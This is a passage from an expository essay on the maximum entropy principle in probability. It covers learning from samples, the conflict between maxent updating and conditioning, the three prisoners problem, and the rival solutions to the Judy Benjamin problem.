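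Physicists often do know which quantities are relevant. For a gas in thermal equilibrium, energy is the relevant quantity, even though nobody ever knows its exact expected value. Jaynes suggested a test for relevance: if an effect is reproducible, any details that the experimenters did not reproduce cannot matter to it. No comparable theory identifies the average as the relevant quantity for an unfamiliar die. Caticha would still maximise entropy in such a case, but says there is no guarantee that the predictions will be good.

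### Ninety red balls

Suppose someone draws 100 balls from an urn, putting each one back, and 90 are red. Under Jaynes's rule, the next ball has a 0.9 probability of being red.

They could also apply maxent to whole sequences of draws and treat the 100 results as known facts. With no constraint linking the draws, all 2¹⁰¹ sequences of 101 draws are equally probable. Only two of them start with the observed results, and one of those ends in red, so the probability of red is 1/2. It would still be 1/2 after a million red balls in a row. *The zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, mentions that Jaynes described such a reasoner as a "poorly informed robot".

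This happens because maximum entropy treats the draws as independent by default, the same assumption that made 0.42 look sensible for rain and a late train. If the draws are independent, no draw is evidence about any other.

Carnap's continuum of inductive logics, which he described in 1952, includes both answers as special cases. The logics differ in a parameter λ that can be anything from 0 to infinity. (It is unrelated to the multipliers in the exponential formula.) If r of n draws were red, the probability that the next is red is

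(r + λ/2) / (n + λ).

This amounts to adding λ imaginary draws, half of them red, to the real ones.

| λ | After one draw, which was red | After 90 red in 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.892 |
| 10 | 0.545 | 0.864 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 0.700 |
| ∞ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Jaynes's rule corresponds to λ = 0, and equal weights on sequences correspond to λ = ∞. Neither is a sensible way to learn about an urn, since a reasoner with λ = 0 is certain of red after a single red ball, and one with λ = ∞ never changes their mind. Most people would want a value in between, but Williamson notes that Carnap gave little guidance about which to choose.

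### Leaving the sample to statistics

Williamson replies that a logic doesn't have to learn from samples. Finding the right premises may take hard work, but deductive logic covers only what follows from them. He treats inductive logic the same way. The reasoner uses statistics to work out what the sample shows about the chance of red, then adds the result as a premise about each later draw.

He uses confidence intervals for this. A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95 per cent of samples. The reasoner takes the narrowest interval in which they are prepared to infer that the chance lies, and requires their degree of belief that the next ball is red to fall inside it. For 90 red balls in 100, a standard formula (Wilson's) gives these results:

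| Confidence level | Range for the chance of red | Maxent's probability of red |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.840 to 0.939 | 0.840 |
| 95% | 0.826 to 0.945 | 0.826 |
| 99% | 0.796 to 0.954 | 0.796 |

This reasoner learns from samples, and the size of the sample affects its belief. With 9,000 red balls in 10,000, the 95 per cent interval starts at 0.894, so the belief rises from 0.826 to 0.894. But "prepared to infer" leaves the reasoner to choose a confidence level, which raises much the same difficulty as choosing Carnap's λ. For the sample that gave 0.826, the 95 per cent level gives the same answer as λ = 23, and the 99 per cent level the same as λ = 35. The method also treats the interval as settled once the reasoner has accepted it, although on average one 95 per cent interval in twenty misses the true chance.

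A LessWrong reader of Williamson's 2010 book raised a more basic objection in a post titled *In Defense of Objective Bayesianism*. The reader could not think of any evidence that would raise a probability above 0.8 regardless of the prior. For a subjective Bayesian this is right, because for any finite sample, some prior is strong enough to keep the probability below 0.8. Williamson's evidential norm rules out such priors, so the objection has force only for someone who already rejects that norm.

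The separation does have a clear advantage. Carnap's methods treat the draws as exchangeable, so the number of red balls matters but their order does not. Carnap's answer stays the same even if the ten balls that were not red were the last ten drawn, although most people would then suspect that somebody had swapped the urn. Williamson points out that a reasoner who leaves learning from samples to statistics can assume exchangeability where it is appropriate and drop it elsewhere.

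### Models that link the draws

A reasoner can choose a prior that makes the draws depend on one another, instead of using the result of a statistical test. Statisticians often do this with a hierarchical model. They suppose that the urn has some unknown chance of giving red, treat the draws as independent given that chance, and put a probability distribution over its possible values. Each draw then gives evidence about the chance, and so about later draws.

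A mixture of exponential distributions is not usually exponential itself, but Brewer (2026) shows in *Bayesian Hierarchical Models and the Maximum Entropy Principle* that it still maximises entropy, under a different constraint. Jaynes's rule fixes the average of a quantity, such as the number of red balls, whereas Brewer fixes the quantity's whole probability distribution. Fixing the distribution still amounts to a set of ordinary constraints, because the probability of each value can be written as an average, just as the probability of rain can.

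The solution multiplies each sequence's starting weight by a factor that depends only on that quantity. A hierarchical model built from exponential distributions has exactly this form.

For example, suppose the constraint on the urn is that every number of red balls in 101 draws, from 0 to 101, has the same probability, 1/102. Maxent then divides each 1/102 equally among the sequences with that number of red balls. There are 91/11 times as many sequences with 90 red balls as with 91, so each sequence with 91 is 91/11 times as probable as each sequence with 90. After 90 red balls in 100 draws, the probability that the next is red is therefore 91/102, or 0.892, which is Carnap's answer with λ = 2.

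So maxent allows learning from samples if the constraints link the draws, but this doesn't help decide how fast to learn. Any exchangeable distribution gives the same probability to all sequences with the same number of red balls, so it maximises entropy under some constraint of this type. That includes every method in Carnap's continuum. Brewer presents the result as a way to see what information a hierarchical model assumes, without arguing that the information is right.

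Brewer does explain why one might want a different constraint. If 100 quantities can each be anything from 0 to 100 and we make all combinations equally probable, their average is almost certain to be close to 50, with a standard deviation of only 2.89. He suggests that this may be an unintended consequence of a naive uniform prior, not something the reasoner has grounds to believe.

A hierarchical model can also learn the wrong things. If we model the die with the exponential formula and an unknown multiplier, the model uses only the average of the throws. After 10,000 throws with 5,000 fours and 5,000 fives, it gives a six a probability of about 0.347 on the next throw, although no six has come up. Porta Mana makes this objection in general terms. Adding a second average from the same throws, such as the average of the squares, does not change the model's predictions. Using that information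 requires a different model.

He prefers to spread probability over all possible long-run frequencies of the six faces. One version of this prior gives more weight to frequencies with high entropy, and a number L sets how much more. If L is large and there are far more throws than L, the predictions are close to those of maxent with Jaynes's rule. If L is far larger than the number of throws, the prior outweighs the data and the predicted probability of each face stays near 1/6.

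On this view, maxent approximates Bayesian updating from one particular prior, and the approximation is good only when the sample is large. This explains when Jaynes's rule is safe better than Jaynes's own defence does. But it gives maxent no independent justification, and Porta Mana concludes that maxent "is not a principle at all". He notes that appealing to entropy again to justify the prior doesn't determine L and seems to lead to an infinite regress.

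### Answers at the end of the range

If the evidence is that the chance of red is between 0.7 and 0.8, maxent gives exactly 0.7. Entropy rises as the probabilities of red and not-red get closer, so maxent picks the end of the range nearest to 1/2, or 1/2 itself if the range includes it. The other end has no effect, so a range from 0.7 to 0.71 and one from 0.7 to 0.99 both give 0.7.

The same thing happens with any number of states. *Invariant Equivocation* proves that if the permitted distributions form a closed convex set that excludes the uniform one, the maxent distribution always lies on the boundary of the set. The paper argues that a point inside the set would be a more natural estimate of a chance.

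The best argument for 0.7 is that it has the smallest worst-case expected logarithmic loss. But the answer is odd if degrees of belief should reflect chances. After 90 red balls in 100, the reasoner believes in red to degree 0.826 while being confident that the chance of red is higher. If they charge 83 cents for a ticket that pays 1 euro on red, and the chance is really 0.9, they lose an average of 7 cents per ticket. Similarly, if a forecaster gives a probability of 0.7 to many events, each with a chance between 0.7 and 0.8, more than 70 per cent of them will probably happen, and the forecaster could have predicted this.

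*Invariant Equivocation* quotes Paris's reply that maxent's probabilities express degrees of belief and are not "estimates of objective probabilities". This is consistent, but it is awkward for Williamson, who wants beliefs to match chances as far as the evidence allows. His norm only requires the belief to be somewhere in the range, which is not enough for a reasoner who wants it to be near the actual chance.

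### Averaging over the permitted chances

Masterton's centre-of-mass rule averages the permitted chances instead, which gives 0.75 for a range from 0.7 to 0.8. *Invariant Equivocation*, which Masterton wrote with Landes, shows that this rule also maximises entropy, but the entropy is that of a density over the possible chances, not of the degrees of belief as in Williamson's approach. The density with the most entropy is uniform, and the expected chance under it is the centre of mass of the permitted set.

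The paper proves that spreading belief over possible densities as well, and over densities of those, and so on, makes no difference as long as the reasoner has no evidence about these extra levels. Williamson has called the worry that the reasoner should then keep adding levels without end the "uncertainty escalator".

Averaging also makes the result depend less on the confidence level. For 90 red balls in 100, the midpoints of the three intervals are 0.889, 0.885 and 0.875, while maxent gives 0.840, 0.826 and 0.796.

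In a larger version of the coin-machine example, the chance of heads is between 0.48 and 0.52 for coins from machine A, between 0.54 and 0.72 for coins from a second machine, and between 0.68 and 0.84 for coins from fifty other machines. If the reasoner uses only the range of chances that these machines allow, maxent gives heads a probability of 0.5, no matter how many machines of the third kind there are. Masterton's original rule gives 0.668, also regardless of the number of machines.

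The paper therefore gives each machine the same probability, 1/52, and averages within each machine's range, which puts heads at 0.753. Williamson could also use the machines. If the coin is equally likely to have come from any of them, its overall chance of heads lies between 0.673 and 0.832, and maxent gives 0.673. This is far better than 0.5 but still the lowest value the evidence allows.

Averaging can give a value that the evidence excludes. If the chance is either between 0.1 and 0.3 or between 0.5 and 0.8, the average is 0.47. The average also moves closer to maxent's answer as the reasoner adds unrelated propositions to the language, as it did for rain. Averaging also doesn't learn from a sample by itself. If the first 100 draws are known and no constraint links them to the next one, every chance from 0 to 1 is still permitted for that draw, so the average is 1/2.

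Even with a confidence interval, the average ignores some of the information in the sample. Drawing 90 red balls in 100 is about nine times as probable if the chance of red is 0.9 as if it is 0.826, yet a uniform density over the interval gives both values the same weight. A reasoner could instead start with equal weights on all chances from 0 to 1, then weight each by how probable it makes the sample. This gives 0.892 for the next ball and needs no interval or confidence level, but it works by conditioning a prior over chances on the draws.

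## Updating beliefs, and the conflict with conditioning

Weighting each possible chance of red by how probable it makes the sample is a case of conditioning, the rule most Bayesians use to learn from events. Minimum relative entropy updating extends conditioning to evidence that isn't an event, such as a forecast or an expected delay. The extension causes no trouble for some evidence, but for the rest, an agent who updates this way can often predict which way their beliefs will move before learning anything, which a conditioning agent can never do.

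### Where the rules agree

The commuter's past experience gave 0.4 to a wet, late day, 0.1 to a wet, punctual one, 0.1 to a dry, late one and 0.4 to a dry, punctual one, and a forecast then fixed rain at 0.7. To see why the rule handles the forecast as it does, sort the states into groups U, here the wet days and the dry days. The relative entropy of a new distribution P to the prior Q then splits into two parts:

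Σ P(s) log(P(s)/Q(s)) = Σ P(U) log(P(U)/Q(U)) + Σ P(U) D(U).

The sums on the right run over the groups, and D(U) is the relative entropy of the new probabilities given U with respect to the old probabilities given U. The forecast fixes every P(U), so the first part is the same for all permitted distributions. The second part is never negative, and it is 0 only if the probabilities within each group keep their old proportions. The chance of a delay therefore stays at 0.8 on wet days and 0.2 on dry ones, so the train is late with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62.

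The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed this way of updating in the 1960s without appealing to entropy, and philosophers call it Jeffrey's rule. It applies whenever the evidence fixes the probabilities of non-overlapping groups that together cover every possibility. If the evidence gives one group probability 1, Jeffrey's rule is the same as conditioning on that group. Grünwald and Halpern (2003), in *Updating Probabilities*, treat minimum relative entropy updating as a generalisation of both conditioning and Jeffrey's rule.

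The result of conditioning doesn't depend on the order in which evidence arrives, but the result of Jeffrey's rule can. Suppose the commuter, now at 0.7 for rain and 0.62 for a late train, hears that the probability of a late train is 0.5. Jeffrey's rule lowers rain to 0.636, so the forecast of 0.7 no longer holds. If the train report arrives first, it changes nothing, because the prior already gave a late train 0.5, and the forecast then moves the commuter to 0.7 for rain and 0.62 for a late train. Imposing both constraints at once gives a third answer, with probabilities of 0.467 for rain and a late train, 0.233 for rain and a train on time, 0.033 for no rain and a late train, and 0.267 for no rain and a train on time. The commuter has to decide whether the forecast still applies when the next report arrives.

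Whether to keep an old constraint after learning something new can matter a great deal. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld imagines someone who knows that the expected score on a die is 3.5, and so gives each face 1/6, then learns that the throw came out even. Conditioning gives 2, 4 and 6 a probability of 1/3 each. Maximizing entropy again with the expected score still at 3.5 gives them 0.47, 0.32 and 0.22. Williamson (2009), in *Objective Bayesianism, Bayesian conditionalisation and voluntarism*, replies that the uneven answer is correct if the evidence still fixes the expected score, and that the conflict need not arise if it doesn't. But an average of 3.5 over all throws doesn't determine the average over even ones, so 1/3 each is the sensible answer for an ordinary die, and the formula alone doesn't show that the constraint should be dropped.

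### Friedman and Shimony's result

In 1971 Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony published an argument that maxent conflicts with the laws of probability. Its simplest version concerns a quantity that can be 1, 2 or 3. An agent starts with a probability of 1/3 for each value and expects to learn the mean. Using minimum relative entropy updating, the agent will then give the three values weights of 1, x and x², where x depends on the mean. The probability of the middle value is

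x / (1 + x + x²) = 1 / (1 + x + 1/x).

Since x + 1/x is at least 2, and equals 2 only when x is 1, this probability is below 1/3 for every mean except 2.

| Mean learned | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.616 | 0.268 | 0.116 |
| 1.8 | 0.438 | 0.323 | 0.238 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 2.5 | 0.116 | 0.268 | 0.616 |

If an agent updates by conditioning, their current probability is the average of the probabilities they might hold after learning something new, weighted by how likely each one is. This follows from the law of total probability, P(2) = Σ P(2 | m) P(m), where m is the mean they learn. Here none of the possible later probabilities is above 1/3, so their average can be 1/3 only if the agent is already certain that the mean will be 2. Williamson, who defends maxent, agrees that such prior certainty would be ridiculous.

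An agent who isn't certain can predictably lose money. Suppose a ticket pays 1 euro if the value is 2. The agent will buy it for 33 cents and, after learning that the mean is 1.5 or 2.5, sell it for 27 cents. The agent loses 6 cents whatever the value turns out to be, and a bookmaker can arrange this without inside knowledge.

The conditional limit theorem shows that conditioning on the average of a long run leads to the minimum relative entropy answer for a single trial. This is consistent with Friedman and Shimony's result because the theorem assumes independent draws from a known distribution. If that distribution is uniform over 1, 2 and 3, the agent is almost certain beforehand that the average of a long run will be close to 2, since the chance that 1,000 draws average 1.5 or less is below 1 in 10⁸⁵. The agreement therefore holds for an agent who meets Friedman and Shimony's condition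 almost exactly.

### Three prisoners

One way to diagnose the conflict is to ask what an agent should have conditioned on. Suppose that two of three prisoners, *a*, *b* and *c*, will be executed, and *a* doesn't know which. He asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer names *b*. If *a* only rules out the state in which *b* survives, the chance he gives himself of being spared rises from 1/3 to 1/2. The same reasoning would have given 1/2 if the jailer had named *c*, so *a* could have reached 1/2 without asking.

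The mistake is to condition on "b will die" when what a has learned is that the jailer *said* b will die. Representing this requires a larger set of states that includes what the jailer says. Grünwald and Halpern call the original set the "naive" space and the larger one the "sophisticated" space. Let p be the probability that the jailer names b when a is spared and the jailer could truthfully name either of the other prisoners.

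| Who is spared | Whom the jailer names | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | b | p/3 |
| a | c | (1 − p)/3 |
| b | c | 1/3 |
| c | b | 1/3 |

The two rows in which the jailer names b have a total probability of (1 + p)/3, so a's chance of being spared, once he hears "b", is p/(1 + p). If the jailer picks at random, p is 1/2 and a's chance stays at 1/3. His chance rises to 1/2 only if the jailer always names b when he can, in which case a would know he was certain to die if he heard "c".

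Conditioning in the original space gives the right answer only if the agent was equally likely to receive the message in every state that the message leaves open. Statisticians call this condition "coarsening at random". It always holds if the possible messages never overlap, as with the different readings of a thermometer. Grünwald and Halpern prove that if there are two possible messages and they overlap, the condition cannot hold for both unless the overlap has probability 0 or 1.

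Jeffrey's rule agrees with conditioning in the larger space under a similar condition, that all states within a group make the report equally likely. This is demanding, but they show that some process can always meet it when all the reports concern the same non-overlapping groups. For example, suppose chance first picks a forecast, then picks rain or no rain with the forecast's probabilities, and then picks the remaining details in the usual proportions. A commuter who applies Jeffrey's rule to the forecast will get exactly the same result as conditioning in the larger space.

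### Overlapping reports

Minimum relative entropy updating has no comparable guarantee once the groups overlap. Suppose the commuter gives each combination of rain and lateness 0.25 and knows that the radio will broadcast one of two equally likely reports. One gives rain 0.7 and a late train 0.6, and the other gives rain 0.3 and a late train 0.4. The probabilities in each report are correct given that it is broadcast. The rule assigns rain and a late train together 0.42 after the first report and 0.12 after the second, so the commuter expects an average of 0.27 after the broadcast, although their current degree of belief is 0.25. Conditioning would keep the average at 0.25, so at least one of the two answers must differ from what conditioning gives, whatever the station's procedure.

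The trouble comes from the exponential form of the solution, which multiplies the prior probability of each state by a common factor, and also by r if it rains and by l if the train is late. The average of the results over the two reports must equal the prior in all four states. Algebra shows that this is possible only if r is 1 for both reports or l is 1 for both. If l is 1, the figure for trains already follows from the figure for rain, and Jeffrey's rule would have been enough.

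Grünwald and Halpern call such reports "Jeffrey-like". They prove that when two reports are possible, the rule can match conditioning in the larger space for both only if both are Jeffrey-like. If we plot every pair of probabilities as a point in a square, the Jeffrey-like pairs cover zero area. When more than two reports are possible, a few isolated combinations are exceptions to the theorem. Seidenfeld had proved a similar result in 1986 for reports of a conditional probability, under very weak assumptions, and the statistician Philip Dawid later generalised it considerably.

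Grünwald and Halpern concede that the larger space also has problems. An agent may not know what else the source could have said, and may realise only after hearing the message that this matters. They suggest that ignoring awkward information often does better, in a precise sense, than any of the three rules.

### Does conditioning have the last word?

Jaynes replied to Friedman and Shimony that they treat a constraint as if it were an event. "The mean is 1.5" describes a probability distribution, not which of the values 1, 2 or 3 will occur, and on his view it has no probability of its own by which to weight an average. He is right that the constraint is not an event defined on the original list of states. But an agent learns a constraint through an event, such as a broadcast or a message from a laboratory, and can have expectations about such events. The three prisoners problem shows why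 these expectations matter.

In the 1980s the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed that entropy methods describe supposing rather than learning. A commuter can suppose that the mean delay is 5 minutes and work out the consequences, then do the same for 15 minutes. Both suppositions lower the probability of a 10-minute delay from 1/3 to 0.268. This is not a problem, because the commuter won't find out which supposition is true and has no need to average over them. The proposal removes the contradiction but gives up a lot, because a theory of supposition doesn't tell the commuter what to believe after hearing a forecast.

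Williamson takes the opposite course and argues that where the two rules disagree, conditioning should give way. His own method is not minimum relative entropy updating from the previous distribution. He maximises entropy afresh each time, subject to all the evidence the agent then has. He shows that the result agrees with conditioning when four things are true:

- The new evidence is an event among the agent's states.
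- Learning it imposes no constraint except that this event has probability 1.
- It is consistent with the earlier constraints.
- The beliefs that conditioning would produce still satisfy those constraints.

He then argues that maxent does better whenever one of these fails. In an example he takes from Bacchus and others, an agent knows that Peterson is Scandinavian and believes to degree 0.2 that he is a Swede. The agent also gives probability 0.2 to the claim that 80 per cent of Scandinavians are Swedes, and thinks there is an even chance that Peterson is a Swede if this claim is true. On learning that it is true, a conditioning agent believes to degree 0.5 that Peterson is a Swede. Maxent gives 0.8, which is plainly better, but the problem is the agent's odd prior rather than conditioning. Most Bayesians would say that someone who knows only that 80 per cent of Scandinavians are Swedes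 should believe to degree 0.8 that Peterson is one, and conditioning on a prior that respects this also gives 0.8. Williamson accepts that the conflict then disappears, but points out that subjective Bayesians who add such a norm become less subjective.

His case is stronger for evidence nobody foresaw. To condition on a message, an agent needs a prior probability for each proposition given that message. If the agent invents this number after hearing the message, conditioning rules out nothing. A doctor could raise the probability that a patient has cancer from 0.5 to 0.99 on learning that the moon is not made of blue cheese, then justify the change as conditioning by announcing a suitable prior.

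In reply to the bookmaker argument, Williamson argues that avoiding guaranteed losses over time is a poor test of an updating rule. If everyone knows that your belief in a proposition will not fall, a bookmaker can profit from any change in it, even one that comes from conditioning. This example is less damaging than it looks, because a conditioning agent who knew that a belief could only stay or rise would already hold it at the higher level. Such an agent's belief today is the average of the beliefs it might hold tomorrow. Williamson's own view is most awkward when people can foresee a change in their beliefs. On that view, someone who knows that they will learn a mean tomorrow, and that almost any mean will lower their belief in 2, must still hold that belief at 1/3 today.

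### The Judy Benjamin problem

Van Fraassen devised the best-known example of the conflict in 1981, taking its heroine from the film *Private Benjamin*. Judy Benjamin's patrol is lost during war games in an area divided into Blue territory, which is her own side's, and Red territory, which is the opponents'. Each territory has a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area, and Judy gives each of the four areas probability 1/4. She radios her headquarters and describes what she can see. The duty officer can't tell which territory she is in, but says that if it is Red, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the Headquarters Company area. Then the radio fails. How confident should Judy now be that she is in Blue territory?

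Let x be her new probability for Blue. The message requires 3/4 of the rest to go to Red Headquarters and 1/4 to Red Second Company. Nothing distinguishes the two Blue quadrants, so each gets x/2. By the formula that split relative entropy into two parts, the departure from her prior is

x log(x/0.5) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/0.5) + (1 − x)K.

K is the relative entropy of 3-to-1 odds relative to even odds, which is log 2 − 0.562 = 0.131 nats. Setting the derivative to zero gives log(x/(1 − x)) = K, so the odds of Blue to Red are exp(0.131) = 1.140 and the probability of Blue, x, is 0.533. Each Blue quadrant gets probability 0.266, Red Headquarters 0.351 and Red Second Company 0.117.

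The last term explains the shift, because any probability that stays in Red must depart from the even split and incurs a penalty of K, while probability moved to Blue does not. K equals log 2 minus the entropy of the split, so it grows as the odds become more uneven. Since K is never negative, Blue never falls below 0.5.

| P(Red Headquarters given Red) | P(Blue) |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 0.75 | 0.533 |
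| 0.9 | 0.591 |
| 0.99 | 0.654 |
| 1 | 0.667 |

Odds that favour Second Company have the same effect. As Grove and Halpern (1997) point out in *Probability Update*, Judy could know beforehand that some such message was coming and that nearly any version would make her more confident of being in Blue. This is Friedman and Shimony's objection again. Van Fraassen reported that in informal surveys at seminars and conferences, people overwhelmingly said that the probability of Blue should stay at 0.5.

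He still rejected that answer, because of a point he credited to Peter Williams. If the officer had told Judy that she was certain to be in the Headquarters area if she was in Red, she would in effect have learned that she wasn't in Red Second Company. Conditioning on that leaves three equally probable quadrants, two of them Blue, so the probability of Blue rises to 2/3. A rule that keeps it at 0.5 for every other message would have to jump to 2/3 at the extremes. *Judy Benjamin is a Sleeping Beauty* (Bovens, 2010) treats this limiting case as a problem in itself.

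Logarithmic loss is another way to compare 0.5 with 0.533. With the maxent probabilities, Judy's expected loss is 1.323 nats wherever she is. If she leaves Blue at 0.5 and splits Red 3 to 1, her expected loss is 1.386 nats in Blue and 1.255 in Red. Blue is the worse case because she knows less about her position there. Maxent reduces her loss in that case by giving Blue more probability, which is a cautious choice but doesn't mean she has evidence that she is in Blue.

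### What the duty officer knew

Whether the probability of Blue should rise depends on the evidence behind the officer's message, which the story leaves out. Suppose Judy told the officer that she could see a hill, and that a hill is visible from three quarters of the Red Headquarters area, a quarter of the Red Second Company area, and some share h of Blue. If she is in Red, the odds that she is in the Headquarters area are then 3 to 1, as the officer said, whatever h is. But conditioning on the hill gives Blue a probability of h/(h + 0.5), which is 0.17 if h is 0.1, 0.5 if h is 0.5, 0.533 if h is 0.57, and 2/3 if a hill is visible from everywhere in Blue. All of these probabilities are consistent with the message, and the competing solutions differ over how Judy should handle the missing information.

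Grove and Halpern read the message as a fact about the officer's beliefs, not as an instruction to adopt certain odds. They assume that Judy starts by spreading her belief evenly over all the distributions the officer might have over the four quadrants, and that he would always have reported his odds within Red and nothing else. They also assume that she trusts him, so her belief in each quadrant is the average of the beliefs he might hold. The officer's odds within Red are then independent of his belief in Blue, so Judy learns nothing about Blue from hearing them, and her belief in Blue stays at 0.5 whatever odds he reports. This holds even for the extreme message, because they take a reported probability of 1 to mean "within a tiny margin of 1".

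In *Regression to the Mean and Judy Benjamin*, McCutcheon objects that the even spread is unrealistic because it makes the officer's probability for Blue over 390 times as likely to fall between 0.267 and 0.268 as between 0 and 0.001, although an officer with good evidence for Red would have a probability for Blue near 0. He adds that Grove and Halpern's assumption does not cover a prior that isn't equal over the quadrants. Other Dirichlet distributions, the family that includes the even spread, can fix both problems without changing the answer. The family can match any prior and any amount of expertise, and in every member the odds within Red are independent of the probability of Red. The whole argument depends on that independence, and Grove and Halpern admit that their assumptions, though reasonable, are not the only possible ones.

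Douven and Romeijn (2009), in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, require the probability of Red to stay the same, since Judy has learned nothing that seems relevant to it. They use Adams conditioning, a rule that the philosopher Richard Bradley proposed in 2005 and named after Ernest Adams. It changes the probabilities of Headquarters and Second Company conditional on Red to 3/4 and 1/4, and leaves unchanged the probability of Red and all probabilities conditional on the finer possibilities. Judy ends up with 1/4 for each Blue quadrant, 3/8 for Red Headquarters and 1/8 for Red Second Company. As Douven and Romeijn note, this is Jeffrey's rule applied to Blue, Red Headquarters and Red Second Company, with probabilities 1/2, 3/8 and 1/8.

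Williamson argues that the intuition behind 0.5 begs the question. On his view, maxent is not meant to preserve old beliefs, and Judy should spread her belief as evenly as possible over the four quadrants, which is not the same as spreading it evenly between Blue and Red. His answer therefore depends on how the map is divided. If Blue were not divided into two areas, maximising entropy afresh would give it a probability of 0.363. Minimum relative entropy updating from a prior of 0.5 for Blue gives 0.533 on either map, so it avoids this problem with Williamson's method.

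### Learning a conditional

Douven and Romeijn also dispute van Fraassen's argument from the extreme case. Conditioning on "not in Red Second Company" means treating the officer's "if" as the material conditional, which is true whenever its first part is false. Learning a material conditional lowers the probability of that first part unless the second part was already certain given it. They think that learning an "if" statement often shouldn't have this effect. For example, Sarah and Marian plan to have drinks at a hotel, and Marian finds out that a wedding party will occupy the inside area if it rains. She tells Sarah that if it rains tomorrow, they can't have drinks at the hotel. Sarah shouldn't conclude that rain has become less likely.

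In other cases, learning a conditional should make its first part less probable. Kate strongly doubts that Henry could shoot anybody, and an inspector tells her that if Henry robbed the jeweller, he also shot him. She becomes more confident that Henry wasn't the robber. To cover both kinds of case, Douven and Romeijn attach weights to the states, so that beliefs with high weights resist change. Suppose Kate gives a probability of 0.8 to Henry being the robber and 0.2 to his being the shooter, and learns only that the odds are 3 to 1 that he was the shooter if he was the robber. With equal weights, the probability that he was the robber falls slightly to 0.71, and the probability that he was the shooter rises to 0.68. With weights of 100 on the states in which he was the shooter, the probability that he was the shooter stays at 0.20, and the probability that he was the robber drops to 0.13.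 Douven and Romeijn say little about where the weights come from, and suggest that choosing a rule may be an art.

Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019), in *Learning From Conditionals*, defend conditioning on the material conditional when the conditional is strict, meaning that the second part is certain given the first. If Judy learns that she can't be both in Red and in Second Company, this rules out one quadrant, so Red unsurprisingly becomes less probable. They answer other counterexamples by also conditioning on other things the agent learned. For example, Harry hears that Sue's father will take her skiing if she passed an exam, and he becomes more confident that she passed because he has also seen her buying a ski outfit. Conditioning on both facts gives this result under plausible assumptions.

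The material conditional is little help with messages that fall short of certainty, such as odds of 3 to 1, and McNamara (2024) lists this among the objections to it. In Judy's case, the conditional amounts to "not in Red Second Company", which her prior already gives probability 3/4. If the message only meant that this conditional had probability 3/4, she would learn nothing. Eva and colleagues instead look for the distribution closest to the prior, and use ideas about accuracy to decide what "closest" should mean. They settle on inverse relative entropy, which swaps the roles of the old and new distributions.

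The swap changes Judy's new probability for Blue from 0.533 to 0.5. The part of inverse relative entropy that depends on this probability, x, is −0.5 log x − 0.5 log(1 − x), which is smallest when x is 0.5. Douven and Romeijn had noticed that inverse relative entropy always gives the same result as Adams conditioning. It picks the permitted distribution with the lowest logarithmic loss as judged by Judy's old beliefs, whereas 0.533 has the lowest worst-case loss. McCutcheon (2019), in *Eva, Hartmann and Rad on Kullback-Leibler Minimization*, reports that an earlier version of their paper had tried to justify ordinary relative entropy, and with it 0.533. Since arguments from accuracy can seem to support both answers, they evidently need careful handling.

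The jump that worried van Fraassen remains. Inverse relative entropy keeps Blue at 0.5 for odds of a million to one, but conditioning, which Eva and colleagues require when the conditional is strict, raises it to 2/3. The 2026 theorem of Trésor and colleagues also shows that only ordinary relative entropy satisfies all their requirements. Inverse relative entropy satisfies the ones about splitting a problem and describing it more coarsely, so anyone who adopts it has to reject one of the others.

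### Between one half and two thirds

McCutcheon argues against leaving the probability of Blue at 1/2 in the extreme case, where the officer says that if Judy is in Red, she is certainly not in Second Company. Suppose he says instead that if she is not in Red Headquarters, she is certainly not in Red Second Company. If the first message leaves Blue at 1/2, then by the same reasoning the second should leave Red Headquarters at 1/4, which raises Blue to 3/4. But an officer who has ruled out only Red Second Company could truthfully say either, so the two messages should lead to the same belief.

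McCutcheon doesn't accept 2/3 either, because the officer's failure to rule out other areas is also evidence. Suppose the officer rules out each quadrant where Judy is *not* with probability s, independently, and reports that he has ruled out Red Second Company but not Red Headquarters or all of Blue. Ruling out all of Blue is harder than ruling out a single quadrant, so his failure to rule out Red Headquarters is stronger evidence that Judy is there than his failure to rule out Blue is that she is in Blue. Conditioning gives Blue a probability of 2/(3 + s), or 0.571 if s is 1/2. McCutcheon argues that the probability of Blue in the extreme case should always lie between 1/2 and 2/3, and that a precise answer is unlikely to emerge without more of the story.

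A defender of maxent can also reach a figure above 0.5 by counting. They divide the map into many equal plots and consider every set of plots in which those in Red Headquarters outnumber those in Red Second Company by 3 to 1. If every such set has equal weight, the average share of a set's plots that lie in Blue approaches 0.551 as the plots get smaller. That limit approaches 2/3 as the odds become extreme. The share exceeds 0.5 because the 3 to 1 requirement limits how many Red plots a set can contain but not how many Blue ones. This supports the direction of maxent's shift but not its size, and only for someone who thinks Judy should give all these sets equal weight.

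The philosopher Anubav Vasudevan offers a different defence, in which Judy is being charitable to her informant rather than trying to be as uncertain as possible. She assumes that his report leaves out nothing relevant. This would make 0.533 a conclusion about the officer's reliability as a reporter, and a reasonable one if he had finished his report. The defence fits the original story poorly, because the radio failed before he could finish.

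| Solution | What it assumes about the message | Blue at odds of 3 to 1 | Blue if Red Second Company is ruled out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum relative entropy | It constrains Judy's own beliefs | 0.533 | 2/3 |
| Grove and Halpern | It reports the officer's odds, which are independent of his belief in Blue | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Douven and Romeijn | It is irrelevant to whether she is in Red | 0.5 | 0.5 |
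| Eva and colleagues, using inverse relative entropy | It constrains her beliefs, which should stay as accurate as possible | 0.5 | 2/3 |
| Counting sets of plots | All sets that fit the odds are equally likely | 0.551 | 2/3 |
| McCutcheon | It comes from an expert who has not ruled out Blue | No exact figure | Between 0.5 and 2/3 |

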